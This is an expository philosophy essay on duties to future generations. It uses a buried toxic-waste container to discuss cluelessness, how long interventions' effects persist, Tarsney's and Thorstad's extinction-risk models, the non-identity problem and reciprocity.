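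A writer called "Impartial Partially" defended bottom-up bracketing by arguing that our reasons for helping come from individual people, not from totals. If an act is worse for one person and we are clueless about its effects on everyone else, that person has a complaint that nobody else can match. The writer concedes that the view may still give no verdict in practice. In later comments, the writer says that our reasons for helping two future people can be impossible to rank, and that enough such people might undermine the case for saving others from malaria today.

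The judges praised the essays but said their minds had not significantly changed, and they withheld a further prize of up to $50,000. They may have been hard to convince, because the essays attacked their own views. Still, none of the winning replies shows how to estimate the total long-run effects of an ordinary act. They mostly offer ways to choose without such an estimate.

### Cluelessness and the death at the well

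Suppose the pessimists are right that we can never tell which act is better in the long run. Even if this meant that we may leave the container alone, as a skeptic might conclude, it wouldn't follow that a death in the year 3000 counts for less than a death today. In the stories about the dictator, the comparison is even because his million victims have their full weight on both sides. In the bednet case, the distant effects make the choice hard only because they would matter so much. If they had no weight, the donor would compare 10 with 1 and buy bednets. Mogensen notes that his argument assumes we don't discount heavily for time. A skeptic therefore can't claim both that distant harms have no moral weight and that our ignorance of them leaves us clueless.

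If the donor could learn whether the probability of running out of resources was 0.3 or 0.8, she would have a strong reason to find out before choosing. She would have no such reason if the fate of future generations didn't matter.

Cluelessness also doesn't depend on how late a harm comes. Saving someone from a leak in 10 years changes who will exist in 1,000 years, so Lenman's argument applies to that rescue as much as to any other. If it excused us from preventing the later death, it would excuse us from preventing the earlier one too. Greaves counts an effect as foreseeable if we have clear overall reason to think it more likely after one act than after another. Such an effect need not come soon. If a new seal would clearly lower the chance of a leak in 1,000 years, that benefit is foreseeable, like the old lady's safe crossing and unlike the imagined dictator. Kollin and colleagues likewise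 deny that bracketing is a discount for time, because we can be more clueless about an earlier effect than about a later one.

The skeptic has a stronger argument if he can show complex cluelessness about the seal itself. Suppose resealing the container would leave a conspicuous mound above it. The mound might warn later people to keep away, or it might attract scavengers who break the seal. If we have real reasons on both sides and no way to weigh them, we are clueless about whether resealing is better even for the person at the well. Bracketing would then set her aside, and the liberal rule would permit us to leave the container where it is. Her death would be no less bad, but we would have no clear reason to think that resealing the container would prevent it.

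## If the future cannot be altered

A simpler objection to resealing the container is that it would make no difference. Someone who raises it can accept that a death in the year 3000 would be as bad as a death today, and that we can estimate its probability. The argument has two premises:

1. We have a reason to act on a harm only if something we can do would make it less likely or less severe.
2. Nothing we can do would make harms in the far future less likely or less severe.

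If both are true, we have no reason to act on those harms.

The first premise is hard to deny. It is close to the principle that "ought implies can": nobody has a duty to do what she is unable to do. The woman with the container can dig it up, but if digging it up can't help to prevent the death, she has no duty to prevent it and no reason to dig.

The argument from lack of influence supports only a limited conclusion. A doctor who can't cure a patient has no reason to operate, but the patient's death is no less bad. She also still has reasons to ease his pain and to look for a cure. Inability can also be our own fault. If the container's owner gambles away the repair money in January, he can't pay for the repair in June, but we can still blame him for gambling it away.

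The argument also does not excuse people who cause distant harms. If burying the container under a valley will lead to a death in 200 years, the people about to bury it can prevent that death by not burying it. The second premise is true of a harm only if the harm will happen whatever we do, somebody else will cause it if we don't, or later events will undo any improvement we make.

### Harms that will happen whatever we do

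Even if an engineer tells the owner that every seal eventually fails, repairing one can still be worthwhile because it delays the leak. Doctors likewise have good reasons to prevent deaths this year, although everyone dies eventually. If the waste loses half its radioactivity every 30 years, a seal that delays the leak by 300 years will reduce the radioactivity of what escapes to about a thousandth of what it would otherwise have been.

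People also mistake very likely harms for inevitable ones. If a repair lowers the chance of a death from 99 percent to 89 percent, the death remains very likely, but the repair does as much good, in expectation, as one that lowers the chance from 10 percent to zero.

For this argument, a harm is inevitable only if we can't influence its timing, size or probability. Few harms to people are like this. In perhaps 500 million years the Sun will make Earth too hot for complex life, and we can't prevent that. But Tarsney finds it implausible that a civilization could last that long and then die out because it had neglected to move to Mars or the moons of Jupiter.

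### Harms that somebody else would cause

A contractor is offered a job burying toxic waste cheaply under a valley, where it will kill one person in 200 years. He wants to refuse, but he believes a rival would take the job and do it the same way. If he is right, refusing will save nobody.

He may be too sure that refusing would make no difference. If there is an 80 percent chance that a rival steps in, refusing gives the victim a 20 percent chance of survival. A rival who does step in may charge more, so that the client looks for a safer site, or may start a year later, after the law has changed.

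But suppose the rival is certain to step in. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit described a case where two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed him. Neither person makes a difference to whether he dies, although together they murder him. Parfit argued that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm someone. The contractor and his rival could prevent the death if both refused, so as a pair they can't claim they were unable to prevent it.

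This explains why taking the job may be wrong, but it doesn't show that refusing does any good. If the rival will go ahead anyway, the person at the well will die whatever the contractor decides. Someone who cares only about outcomes might think the contractor should take the job and spend the fee on a better seal. Being replaceable is much less troubling when the act is a rescue. If a neighbor is certain to reseal the container, we don't need to, because the person at the well will live.

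When many firms contribute to a harm, each can claim that its share is too small to matter. Suppose that 1,000 firms each leave a barrel of waste above an underground lake, and the barrels together kill ten people. If removing all the barrels would save ten lives, then removing them one at a time must save lives at some point. A firm with no idea whether removing its own barrel would save anyone should expect the barrel to cause 0.01 deaths, which is ten deaths divided by 1,000 barrels. A firm that knows more may need a different estimate. For example, if the water already contains many times the lethal dose, removing one barrel will help nobody.

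Some harms may grow by steps too small for anyone to notice. Parfit imagined 1,000 torturers, each of whom presses a button that very slightly increases the pain of each of 1,000 victims. The victims end up in agony, though no torturer has made anyone's pain noticeably worse. Parfit thought that each torturer acts wrongly because of the harm they do together. One torturer's reason to stop is less clear if the other 999 will carry on and no victim would feel any relief.

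### Improvements that do not last

Suppose that we do improve something, such as a law or an institution. It may still make no difference in the far future, because later events have undone it. Tarsney examines this possibility as a challenge to longtermism, the view that what we ought to do depends mainly on effects in the far future. He considers attempts to put the world into a better state that will then last, and he thinks their value depends on four factors. For a campaign to ban the burial of toxic waste under farmland, they are:

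- **Importance:** how much better it is to have the ban than not to have it.
- **Tractability:** how much the campaign raises the chance of a ban.
- **Persistence:** how long a ban would last once it was in force.
- **Complement persistence:** how long the country would otherwise have gone without one.

People often overlook complement persistence, which is how long things would have stayed the same without the intervention. If a campaign wins a ban that the country would otherwise have passed five years later, the campaign adds only five years of the ban, even if the ban lasts forever.

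Tarsney thinks skeptics are best off attacking both persistence and complement persistence, because doubts about how long effects last count mainly against efforts to help the far future. If it is hard to change the world at all, or if apparent improvements do little good, that counts just as much against charity in the present.

He also distinguishes the control challenge from the epistemic challenge more precisely. According to the control challenge, even someone who knew the objective chance of every consequence of every act would usually find no act that substantially improved the prospects of the far future. According to the epistemic challenge, such acts may exist, but none looks much better than the rest on the evidence we have. For example, we would lack control if a country were bound to drift back to its old laws. If some of its institutions were about to settle into a form that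 is very hard to reverse, but nobody could tell which ones, we would lack knowledge instead.

### What an all-knowing author could do

Tarsney thinks the epistemic challenge is much more plausible of the two. He imagines an agent with ordinary human powers who knows the objective chance of every consequence of anything she might do. She could write a book of instructions for putting civilization on a good long-term path. To persuade the right people to follow it, she could include new mathematical theorems, scientific discoveries and surprising predictions that come true. It is hard to believe that she would find no way to do lasting good. Tarsney concludes that if we can't improve the far future, it is because of our ignorance.

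The argument assumes that the chances in the far future depend on what the author does now. Shiller compared the effects of routine acts to the position of a card in a deck that somebody will later shuffle. If a thousand years of chance events shuffle the effects of every act as thoroughly, the author will know all the chances, but they will be nearly equal whatever she does. Her book might guide people well in 2100, but she couldn't make their descendants follow it in 2900. Tarsney therefore needs at least one important difference that chance doesn't erase. Extinction is a good candidate because it is permanent, and the author could at least try to prevent it.

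Even if he is right about her, it isn't clear what that implies about what *we* can do. A man who doesn't know the combination to a safe is still physically able to turn the dial in the sequence that opens it. In one sense he can open the safe, but we wouldn't blame him for failing to.

In *The scope of longtermism*, the philosopher David Thorstad gives a similar example about a donor with $5,000 to spend on preventing childhood blindness. Perhaps there are seventeen children somewhere whose treatment on certain days would greatly improve the long-term future. No donor could work out who they are, so Thorstad doesn't count treating them as one of her options. If "can" means "can knowingly", our ignorance limits our control, so the two challenges are less distinct than they appear.

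Tarsney agrees that the distinction hardly affects how we should rank our options now. But it does affect whether research is worthwhile, because research could fix a lack of knowledge but not a lack of control.

### How quickly a difference fades

A simple model shows how persistence and complement persistence combine. Suppose that a country with the ban loses it at a yearly rate a, and that a country without it adopts one at a yearly rate b. If P is the probability that the ban is in force, then:

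**yearly change in P = −aP + b(1 − P)**

The first term is the chance of losing an existing ban, and the second is the chance of gaining one. Now compare the country's future after a campaign with its future without one, and let D be the difference between the two values of P. When we subtract one equation from the other, the constant b cancels, which leaves:

**yearly change in D = −(a + b)D**

The difference therefore shrinks by the same proportion every year:

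**D after t years = initial D × e^(−(a + b)t)**

If a is 0.1 percent and b is 0.4 percent, the difference halves in about 139 years. The table follows a country that has the ban today and one that doesn't.

| Years from now | Chance of a ban, starting with one | Chance of a ban, starting without one | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 100 points |
| 139 | 90% | 40% | 50 points |
| 500 | 82% | 73% | 8 points |
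| 1,000 | 80.1% | 79.5% | 0.7 points |

In this example, the campaign's effect fades mostly because the country without a ban later adopts one. After a thousand years, both countries will probably have a ban, which is good for the people who live there, and today's campaign will hardly matter.

The total value of a campaign is the sum of its effects over all later years. If it raises the chance of the better state by D, and that state is worth one unit a year, the total is D/(a + b). If D is 0.001, the total is 0.1 units at a combined rate (a + b) of 1 percent and 10 units at 0.01 percent. As with hazard rates, someone unsure of the rate should average the totals, not the rates. If the two rates are equally likely, the expected total is about 5 units, whereas using the average rate would give only 0.2.

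The same reasoning applies to the container, where our repair matters most in the long run if nobody else is likely to make it. Suppose the new seal fails at a rate of 0.05 percent a year. If inspectors visit the site and have a 2 percent chance each year of repairing a bad seal, the difference our repair makes will halve in about 34 years. If everyone forgets the site, halving will take almost 1,400 years.

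An action can be worth taking even if its effects eventually fade. A repair that lasts 139 years protects everyone who drinks from the well in that time, and a later failure doesn't undo that benefit.

### What has lasted in history

Economists have tried to measure how long the effects of past events last, usually by comparing places that an event affected heavily with places that it affected less. As Thorstad reads them, these studies have mostly failed to find lasting effects. He cites studies of the American bombing of Japan and Vietnam, which found no statistically significant differences in standard measures such as population, poverty and consumption between the most and least heavily bombed areas half a century later. Hiroshima and Nagasaki had regained their prewar populations by the mid-1950s.

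Other studies have found effects that lasted for centuries. Places where farmers adopted the plough early seem to have developed a sharper division of labor between men and women. The parts of Africa that lost the most people to the slave trade have less social trust and weaker economies today. Some researchers trace certain personality traits common in Western countries to the influence of the medieval Catholic Church.

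Thorstad advises caution about these results because several are controversial, there are few of them, and most of the events studied also had enormous short-term effects. One critic he cites, the economist Morgan Kelly, has questioned the statistics. Neighboring places tend to resemble each other for many reasons, so a researcher who treats them as independent evidence can easily find a link with the distant past where none exists.

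The bombing studies' negative results are also limited, because the studies compare areas within one country and so can't detect effects on the country as a whole. Failing to find a significant difference doesn't show that there is none. And even if a city's population returns to its earlier size, the deaths are not undone. The studies therefore give little support to the claim that the bombing did no lasting harm, though they suggest that large economic differences between places can disappear within a lifetime.

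Under the formula, a difference that has lost 90 percent of its size after 50 years has a combined rate of about 4.6 percent a year, while one that has lost half its size after 200 years has a rate of about 0.35 percent. These figures suggest that some kinds of change last much longer than others, so applying one rate to them all would be a mistake.

### Tarsney's two models

Tarsney asks how long a difference would have to last for the far future to dominate our decisions. He compares two ways of spending $1 million. One is a public health program in poor countries, which he estimates would add 10,000 years of healthy life. The other is research to reduce the risk of human extinction, and he counts only its benefits after the year 3022.

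In his models, a difference lasts until a "nullifying event" occurs. This can be a catastrophe that destroys civilization after all, or the appearance of another civilization that would have taken our place. The yearly rate of such events, r, plays the role of a + b. If humanity settles other stars, the value of the research is:

**value = p × ∫ (value on Earth + value per star × number of stars settled by year t) × e^(−rt) dt**

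Here p is how much the research raises humanity's chance of surviving until 3022, and the integral adds up the value of all later years. Tarsney calls this the cubic growth model because settlers moving outward at a constant speed fill a sphere whose volume grows with the cube of time. In his steady state model, humanity never settles other stars, so the term for them disappears.

| Quantity | Tarsney's main estimate |
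|---|---|
| Increase in the chance of survival (p) | 2 in 100 trillion |
| Value on Earth | 6 billion healthy life years per year |
| Value per settled star | 300 million healthy life years per year |
| Speed of settlement | One-tenth of the speed of light, from 3022 |
| Stars within 130,000 light years | 200 billion |
| Last year that counts | 100 trillion years ahead, or 500 million if humanity stays on Earth |

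To estimate p, he assumes that if everyone worked only on survival for 1,000 years, they could raise the chance of survival by at least one percentage point. A million dollars buys about two-trillionths of that labor. He considers the resulting estimate far too pessimistic but chose it to make the test hard for longtermism.

This table gives the value of the research as a multiple of the value of the health program:

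| Yearly rate of nullifying events | If humanity settles the stars | If humanity stays on Earth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.0003 | 0.00001 |
| 0.01% | 3.3 | 0.0001 |
| 0.001% | 33,000 | 0.001 |
| 0.0001% | 47 million | 0.01 |

In the cubic growth model, the research is better if the rate is below about 0.0135 percent a year, or one event every 7,400 years. In the steady state model, the rate must be below about 0.0000012 percent a year, or one event every 83 million years. Over much of the cubic model's range, dividing the rate by ten multiplies the value by about 10,000, because the difference lasts ten times as long and reaches a thousand times as many stars.

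Tarsney finds the first threshold plausible but not obviously met, and the second extremely demanding. The second depends heavily on his low estimates, however. If $1 million could reduce the risk by one in ten billion, and life in our solar system became 100 times as valuable as it is now, the research would be better even on Earth at any rate below 0.6 percent a year.

Friedman, Woodworth and Lonsberry, responding to an earlier draft, object that the model starts counting nullifying events only after 1,000 years. Someone who doubts that our efforts will matter in a century won't accept this starting point. Tarsney could answer that p already includes any earlier fading, but he derives p from a share of human labor, not from evidence about fading. At the combined rate of 0.5 percent a year in the example of the ban, more than 99 percent of a difference is gone before his calculation begins.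 The critics also point out that the $1 million might do harm, since people can be wrong about what reduces a risk.

### Tiny chances of enormous benefits

Because we are unsure of the right rate and the right model, Tarsney thinks we should average over the possibilities. He proposes minimum credences that he considers cautious, including 1 in 1,000 that people will settle the stars and, if they do, 1 in 1,000 that nullifying events occur at a rate no higher than 0.0001 percent a year. These two alone make the research worth at least 47 times as much as the health program. He also suggests a minimum credence of one in a million, given settlement, that people will surround stars with computers running happy simulated minds. With all his minimum credences, the research is worth at least 160 billion times as much as the health program.

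The 47-fold advantage comes almost entirely from a very unlikely case in which the research makes the difference between survival and extinction, humanity settles the stars, and nullifying events are very rare. On Tarsney's figures, the chance of all three is about 1 in 50 quintillion. He worries that it may be fanatical to base decisions on such small chances, though he doesn't claim to know what probability is too small to act on. He thinks the decisive probability could be 1 in 100 million or higher with more optimistic estimates.

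Averaging also requires a judgment about whether the future will be good. Except in the case of the simulated minds, Tarsney has to assume that settled stars are on average no worse than empty ones. Friedman and colleagues think he has not justified this assumption and that it makes the case for longtermism look stronger than it is. Tarsney also worries that if civilizations drift between good and terrible conditions, helping one survive for a very long time might not make the future better in expectation. He doubts, however, that the good and the bad would balance so exactly.

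Friedman and colleagues also argue that we can often defend preventing extinction without appealing to the far future. They assume that the seven billion people alive have a median age of about 30 and will live in good health to 70. That gives about 280 billion years of healthy life (they mistakenly write 28 billion), which is 28 million times the benefit of the health program. Tarsney cites an estimate implying that $1 million could lower the risk of extinction by 1 in 10 million. If that is right, and the danger lies in the next few decades, the research would be worth about 2.8 times as much as the health program, counting only people alive today. On Tarsney's own estimate of p, the research would be worth almost nothing to them.

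### When one danger follows another

Preventing one catastrophe does less for the far future if another is likely to follow. Thorstad (2023), in *High risk, low reward*, shows this with a model in which every century of human life has the same value, v, and the same risk of extinction, r. Suppose that we reduce this century's risk by a fraction f. Our chance of surviving it rises by f × r. If we survive, this century and all those after it have an expected value of v/r, because a higher risk means fewer centuries to come. Multiplying the two gives:

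**value of the reduction = f × r × v/r = f × v**

The size of the risk cancels out, so halving this century's risk is worth half a century of human life whether that risk is 20 percent or 2 percent. Even removing it completely is worth only one century.

Thorstad also considers a case in which the value of a century grows in proportion to the number of centuries that have passed. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth half a century when the risk is 20 percent per century, and 500 centuries when it is 0.02 percent. A high risk therefore weakens the case for saving the far future, unless the risk is temporary. Thorstad doubts the claim that the risk will soon fall to a low level, which he calls the "time of perils" hypothesis.

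His result is a serious objection to claims that reducing the risk has astronomical value, but it doesn't make the reduction unimportant. On Tarsney's figures, a century of life on Earth contains 600 billion healthy life years. Spending a million dollars would do as much good as the health program if it cut this century's risk by one part in 60 million.

The long-term risk may also be lower than Thorstad's pessimists think. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, cites the economist Yew-Kwang Ng, who suggested that Stern's figure of 0.1 percent a year is at least ten times too high. In Thorstad's first model, lowering this century's risk by one percentage point is worth about a tenth of a century at Stern's rate, but a century if the rate is a tenth of that.

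*Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad, 2023) applies similar reasoning to published estimates. Bostrom estimates the value of a tiny reduction in extinction risk by assuming that a billion people could live on Earth at a time for a billion years. Humanity would have even a 1 in 100 million chance of lasting that long only if the risk per century were below about two in a million. Many longtermists put this century's risk at 15 to 20 percent.

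Other dangers also reduce the value of preventing any particular one. Using one of their models, Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie estimated that spending $250 billion to reduce the risk of a biological catastrophe by 1 percent would cost $18 to $50 per year of life saved. When Thorstad adds a total extinction risk of 20 percent per century, the cost rises to $7,100 to $20,000. If the spending reduces the risk only in this century, the cost rises to $35,000 to $100,000, compared with about $100 for the best global health programs. But with a total risk of 1 percent, the original estimate hardly changes, provided the spending reduces the biological risk in every century.

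Estimates of the future population may also be much too high. Thorstad cites a projection by the economists Michael Geruso and Dean Spears that only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born if birth rates settle at 1.66 children per woman. He also reruns Tarsney's cubic growth model on the assumption that settlers need about 1,000 years to fill each planet before moving on. This slows the expansion to one two-hundredth of the speed of light and lowers the threshold from 0.0135 percent a year to 0.00145 percent. Both calculations rest on guesses about societies very unlike ours, and birth rates could rise over thousands of years. But Bostrom's number of future lives, which is more than 300,000 times as large as Geruso and Spears's, is also a guess.

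Thorstad accepts that some efforts may avoid these problems. His example is the Space Guard Survey, which cost $70 million and has found about 95 percent of near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometer wide. Asteroid paths are far easier to predict than politics, and avoiding extinction could make a difference for a very long time.

He puts the cost at about $7 per future life saved, assuming ten trillion future lives. But he says that such an asteroid strikes only once in about 6,000 centuries, and that a strike would have a one in a million chance of causing extinction. If the survey protects people for one century, these figures give a cost of about $42,000 per life, several times the cost of saving a life with bednets. With 100 trillion future lives, the two costs would be about the same.

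## Harms to people we do not know

Nobody alive today knows or will ever meet the person who may drink from the well in 200 years. Some people think this reduces what we owe her, even if we could easily prevent her death. They may think so because we don't know what she will want, because she doesn't exist yet, because our choices may decide whether she ever exists, or because she can do nothing for us in return.

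In *What Do We Owe Posterity?*, Partridge (1981) lists eight features of the future that philosophers have offered as reasons to deny duties to future people. He reports that a useful way to test each one is to look for people alive today who share it and ask whether it excuses us for endangering them.

### What future people will want

The philosopher Martin Golding argued in *Obligations to Future Generations* (1972) that we have obligations to future people only to the extent that they belong to our moral community, which depends on whether they will share our idea of a good life. He thought our obligation to promote a generation's good grows weaker the more distant it is, because we know less about what would be good for it. For example, someone who planted oaks in 1800 to supply the navy with timber in 2000 would have left his descendants a pleasant wood, but the navy would no longer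 have needed oak for its warships.

The condition about community is hard to accept. Forrester (2016), in *The problem of the future in postwar Anglo-American political philosophy*, describes the British philosopher Brian Barry's objection that it makes our obligations depend on whether we expect future people to live in ways we recognize. Hubin, in *Justice and Future Generations* (1976), thought that Golding's account leads to an odd kind of relativism. The condition looks even worse when applied to living people, since it is wrong to poison a foreign village's well even if its inhabitants have strange ideals.

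Golding's point about ignorance doesn't depend on the condition, and Kavka answered it separately. In the excerpts on God and the Good Life, he compares our ignorance of future people with a young adult's ignorance of his own old age. A man of twenty-five can't tell whether at sixty-five he will want to travel, do volunteer work or drink beer. But he can be confident he will want good health, food, shelter and security for his family, so it would be foolish to save nothing. Kavka thought we know just as surely that future generations will need food, air, space and fuel for their machines. They will have to meet these needs before they can satisfy most of their other desires, whatever those turn out to be.

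The young man in the analogy will enjoy his savings himself, so we don't share his motive. The analogy also works better for air than for fuel, since future people will still need air, but their machines may run on something nobody has thought of. Golding's doubt, like Ekeli's point about future technology, is therefore a better excuse for not saving a particular fuel than for poisoning the water.

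### Claims of people who do not exist yet

Earl (2011), in *Ontology and the Paradox of Future Generations*, sets out three claims that can't all be true:

1. We have duties to future generations.
2. Future generations do not exist.
3. We can have a duty to someone only if that person exists.

Earl uses "exist" to mean exist now, and "future generations" to mean people whose lives will not overlap with ours. His daughter was five when he wrote, and he thought he had duties to her that concern her life at eighty-five. A granddaughter might be alive in the same year and suffer from the same pollution, but she did not exist yet. Earl keeps the second and third claims, so he concludes that we have no duties to future generations and that they have no rights.

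He considers several ways to give future people some kind of existence now. One is to call them potential people, but he replies that potential people don't have the rights of actual ones. Earl was potentially a man in his seventies, yet no cashier owed him his state's senior citizen discount. That seems right, but it shows only that Earl couldn't claim the discount yet.

Griffith, in *The Rights of Future Persons and the Ontology of Time*, answers Earl with a theory called eternalism. Eternalists hold that past, present and future things are equally real, so a person in 2226 is as real as a person in Tokyo, only distant in time rather than space. She has her rights in 2226, and we have the matching duties now. If "exist" means "exist now," an eternalist accepts Earl's second claim and rejects his third.

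Griffith applies this to an example from Wilfred Beckerman and Joanna Pasek, in which somebody plants a bomb that will explode in two hundred years. Beckerman and Pasek argue that the bomber violates nobody's rights, because his victims do not exist when he plants it. Griffith replies that the planting is part of a violation that is complete only when the bomb goes off.

Beckerman and Pasek also argued that nobody can have a right that is impossible to satisfy. If Billy has destroyed a toy, Tommy can't have a right to it, and if we have burned all the oil, people in 2226 can't have a right to it. Griffith answers that we should ask whether the right can be satisfied when somebody has the duty to satisfy it. Billy can no longer do anything about the toy, but we can still leave some oil in the ground.

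Eternalism is controversial. Presentists believe that only the present is real, and others believe that the past and present are real but the future isn't. It would be surprising if we had to settle this dispute before we could condemn the man with the bomb.

A simpler answer is that claims can arise when people come to exist. Suppose a builder carelessly installs a faulty heater in an empty nursery. A couple conceives a child the following year, and fumes from the heater later poison her. The child had no claims when the builder did the work, but she had one by the time the fumes reached her, and his carelessness violated it. Griffith would object that if the child doesn't exist in any sense when the builder does the work, nothing can explain why he has a duty then. But we often have reasons to act now because of what will be true later. A host has a reason to cook tonight if his guests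 will be hungry tomorrow, although nobody is hungry now.

Even if Earl is right, his conclusion changes less than it seems to, because he thinks we also have duties that we don't owe to anyone in particular, including duties not to pollute or waste water or fuel. He also accepts that failing to stop global warming will cause harm in the distant future. Hubin similarly found it very hard to make sense of owing something now to someone who is not yet a person, and treated talk of such obligations as shorthand.

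It may still matter whether the person at the well has a right that we reseal the container. Partridge (1990), in *On the Rights of Future Generations*, points out that we have to pay our debts before we give to charity, even if the creditor is Exxon and the charity helps the world's poorest people. If future people have rights, our duties to them may be as strict as the duty to repay a debt. But a duty can be strict without being owed to anyone in particular, and Earl's argument doesn't show that his duty not to pollute is weak. His argument also isn't specific to the distant future, because a child who will be born in two years doesn't exist now either.

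### People who owe their existence to the harm

So far, we have assumed in the container example that the same people will be born whether or not we reseal the container. That is unrealistic for a leak in 200 years, since even a brief delay can change who is conceived. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit imagined a community choosing between two energy policies. The risky one gives people a somewhat higher standard of living for the next century but requires burying nuclear waste that may escape in the distant future. The community chooses it, and many centuries later an earthquake releases radiation that kills thousands of people.

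Under the safe policy, entirely different people would have been alive by then, and the victims would never have existed. So if the victims' lives were worth living until the earthquake, the risky policy did not make them worse off. It is then hard to say whom the community has wronged. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem.

Schwartz's case against long-range policies rests on the same reasoning. As Partridge explains in the 1990 essay, Schwartz argued that any effective attempt to improve the distant future also changes who will live then. On this view, the attempt makes nobody better off, so we don't owe it to anyone.

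This argument is about whether the victims of radiation poisoning can complain that *we* wronged them. It doesn't make the poisoning any less bad, since they suffer as much as anyone else would and each loses the rest of their life. Philosophers have responded to the argument in several ways.

Parfit gave up the assumption that an act can be bad only if it is worse for somebody in particular. Suppose 10,000 people will live in a valley whether we choose a risky policy or a safe one. Under the risky policy, 1,000 of them die young, while under the safe policy a different 10,000 people all live to old age. The risky policy has the worse outcome, even though no individual would have been better off under the safe one. Partridge similarly says that moral principles bind us to persons in general, whoever they turn out to be.

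This works well if the same number of people will exist either way. When the numbers differ, we also need a way to compare a smaller, happier population with a larger one. If we add up everyone's well-being, an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living may count as better than a much smaller one whose lives are excellent. Parfit called this the Repugnant Conclusion. But we don't need a complete theory of population to prefer the valley in which nobody dies young.

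Gardner argues in *A Deontological Approach to Future Consequences* that the victims do have a complaint of their own. Her example, modeled on Parfit's, is a new technology that produces a chemical byproduct. We can store the chemical safely for two hundred years, but then it leaks and gives cancer to people who exist only because we used the technology.

On Gardner's definition, something is a harm for a person if she would have been better off in at least some respect had she existed without it, so the comparison is not with never having existed. Cancer is clearly such a harm, and to harm someone is to cause one. By using the technology, we therefore harm the people who get cancer from it, although we don't make them worse off than if we had never used it.

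An opponent can reply that the technology also gave the victims worthwhile lives, which more than make up for the cancer. Gardner answers that using the technology did not cause them to exist. When somebody strikes a match, the striking causes the flame, while the oxygen in the room is only a condition for it. If you agree to water a friend's plants and forget, your failure causes their death, but the Queen of England's failure to water them doesn't, even though they would also have survived if she had watered them. Gardner thinks our use of the technology is likewise only a condition for the future people's lives. In her view, greater benefits can sometimes justify a harmful act, but only if the act itself causes those benefits.

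The distinction is plausible in Gardner's simple examples but harder to apply to the technology. One long chain of events leads from our use of it to the cancer, and another leads through careers and marriages to the victims' births. Gardner says that any theory of causation will do if it separates the two, but she doesn't try to explain why the difference matters morally. The comparison with oxygen is also imperfect, because the oxygen was already in the room, whereas the technology changes who meets whom.

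Her account does help explain different people's responsibility for the container. The company that buried it would cause the poisoning. A passer-by who merely leaves it in the ground may be more like the Queen, unless he has agreed to look after it.

Other philosophers accept that such acts are not wrong. David Boonin defends this answer in *The Non-Identity Problem and the Ethics of Future People* (2014). It avoids the problems of population theory and of causation, but its implications are hard to accept. The community could choose the risky policy to save a few dollars on next year's electricity and do nothing wrong, as long as the thousands who later died had lives worth living. Even on this view, causing a distant harm could still be wrong if the victims' lives were so bad that they would have been better off not existing, or if the harm reached somebody who would have existed anyway.

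Howarth proposes a way around the problem that relies only on our obligations to people who already exist. We have obligations to today's children, who will have obligations to their own children, and so on. We wrong today's children if we leave them a world in which they can't both live well and provide for the next generation. This argument applies to the container only if we fail to give later generations what they need to deal with it. If we tell our children where it is and leave them the money to reseal it, they can still meet their obligations. If we hide it, we may cause some later generation to unknowingly poison its own children.

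The non-identity problem depends partly on time, but it can't justify a discount that grows every year. A leak in 10 years would probably kill someone who is already alive and whose existence therefore doesn't depend on the repair. A leak in 200 years would almost certainly kill someone whose existence does depend on it. The problem gets no worse after that, because the existence of a victim in 1,000 years would depend no more on our choices than that of a victim in 200 years.

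Kavka considered a related worry, that future people may never exist and that present people decide how many there will be. He imagined a poor couple who have some children and would like more. If saving for the later children would leave the present ones in serious need, the couple should have no more children. But if they know they will have more anyway, they should give the later children's interests the same weight as those of the children they already have.

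Kavka concluded that when resources are scarce, a generation may have fewer children in order to consume more, but it must not have children and then leave them without enough. Similarly, we might be justified in leaving the container alone if we made sure that nobody would live in the valley. We can't excuse ourselves by saying that the valley might be empty if we fully expect people to live there.

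Kavka also asked what would happen if everyone alive agreed to have no children so that they could consume and pollute as they liked. This would not be unfair to future people, since there would be none. He still thought a moral person would have reason to care, because future lives would be valuable for the same reasons as ours and because humanity's achievements would end. Someone may reject that view and still think we must not poison the people who will exist.

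### Nothing in return

In 1714, the English essayist Joseph Addison described an elderly college fellow whose colleagues asked him to do something for their successors. Lancaster University's *IEP 511*, a course page on environmental decisions, quotes his irritable answer: "I would fain see Posterity do something for us." Posterity can't repay us, which matters if duties of justice arise only between people who can benefit each other. But on that view, we would also have no duties of justice to many people alive today.

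Rawls also thought that reciprocity with future generations was impossible. In his theory, fair principles are those that people would choose without knowing their own place in society. Forrester explains that Rawls imagined these people as contemporaries who don't know which generation they belong to. They have no reason to save, because their decision can't change how much earlier generations saved for them. Rawls therefore added the assumption that they care about their descendants. Forrester notes that such concern extends only two or three generations ahead, so it would do little to protect someone harmed in 1,000 years.

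Barry wanted a theory that covered "sleepers," his term for actions whose main effects come much later, such as burying the container. He included people from every generation in the imaginary agreement, without telling them when they would live. Someone who might be either the person asked to reseal the container or the person who drinks from the well would probably choose a rule that requires resealing when the cost is moderate. Barry admitted that such an agreement can't settle how many people there should be, because we must know who exists before we can say who takes part. Because the agreement is hypothetical, it also won't persuade people who think that only real exchanges create duties.

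Neighboring generations do exchange benefits. Parents bring up children who later support them, and an encyclopedia article, *Future Generations, Obligations to*, includes the idea of building a longer contract from a series of agreements between overlapping generations. But concern may weaken at each step. If each generation gives its successors' interests nine-tenths of the weight of its own, and a generation lasts 30 years, about half the original concern remains after 200 years and about 3 percent after 1,000 years. A chain of bargains could therefore bring back much of the discounting that Barry's agreement was meant to avoid.

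The reciprocity view is most plausible when it concerns help. I may have no duty to repair a neighbor's roof if he never does anything for anyone, but it would still be wrong for me to poison him. The course page also includes the question of whether part of ethics is specifically about people who are especially vulnerable. A baby beside a road can't do anything for the stranger who finds it, and its helplessness gives the stranger more reason to stop. Future people are vulnerable in the same way, because they can't reward us or defend themselves against us.

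### Victims nobody can name

Suppose a factory pollutes a river, and the pollution will kill one person living downstream. Nobody knows who it will be, and doctors may never be able to tell which death the factory caused. Comparing this victim with two others helps distinguish being unknown from being in the future.

| Victim | Can we name her? | Does she exist now? | Could our act decide whether she exists? | Could she do anything for us? |
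|---|---|---|---|---|
| Villager downstream this year | No | Yes | No | Possibly |
| Child conceived next year | No | No | Yes | Yes, when she grows up |
| Person at the well in 200 years | No | No | Almost certainly | No |

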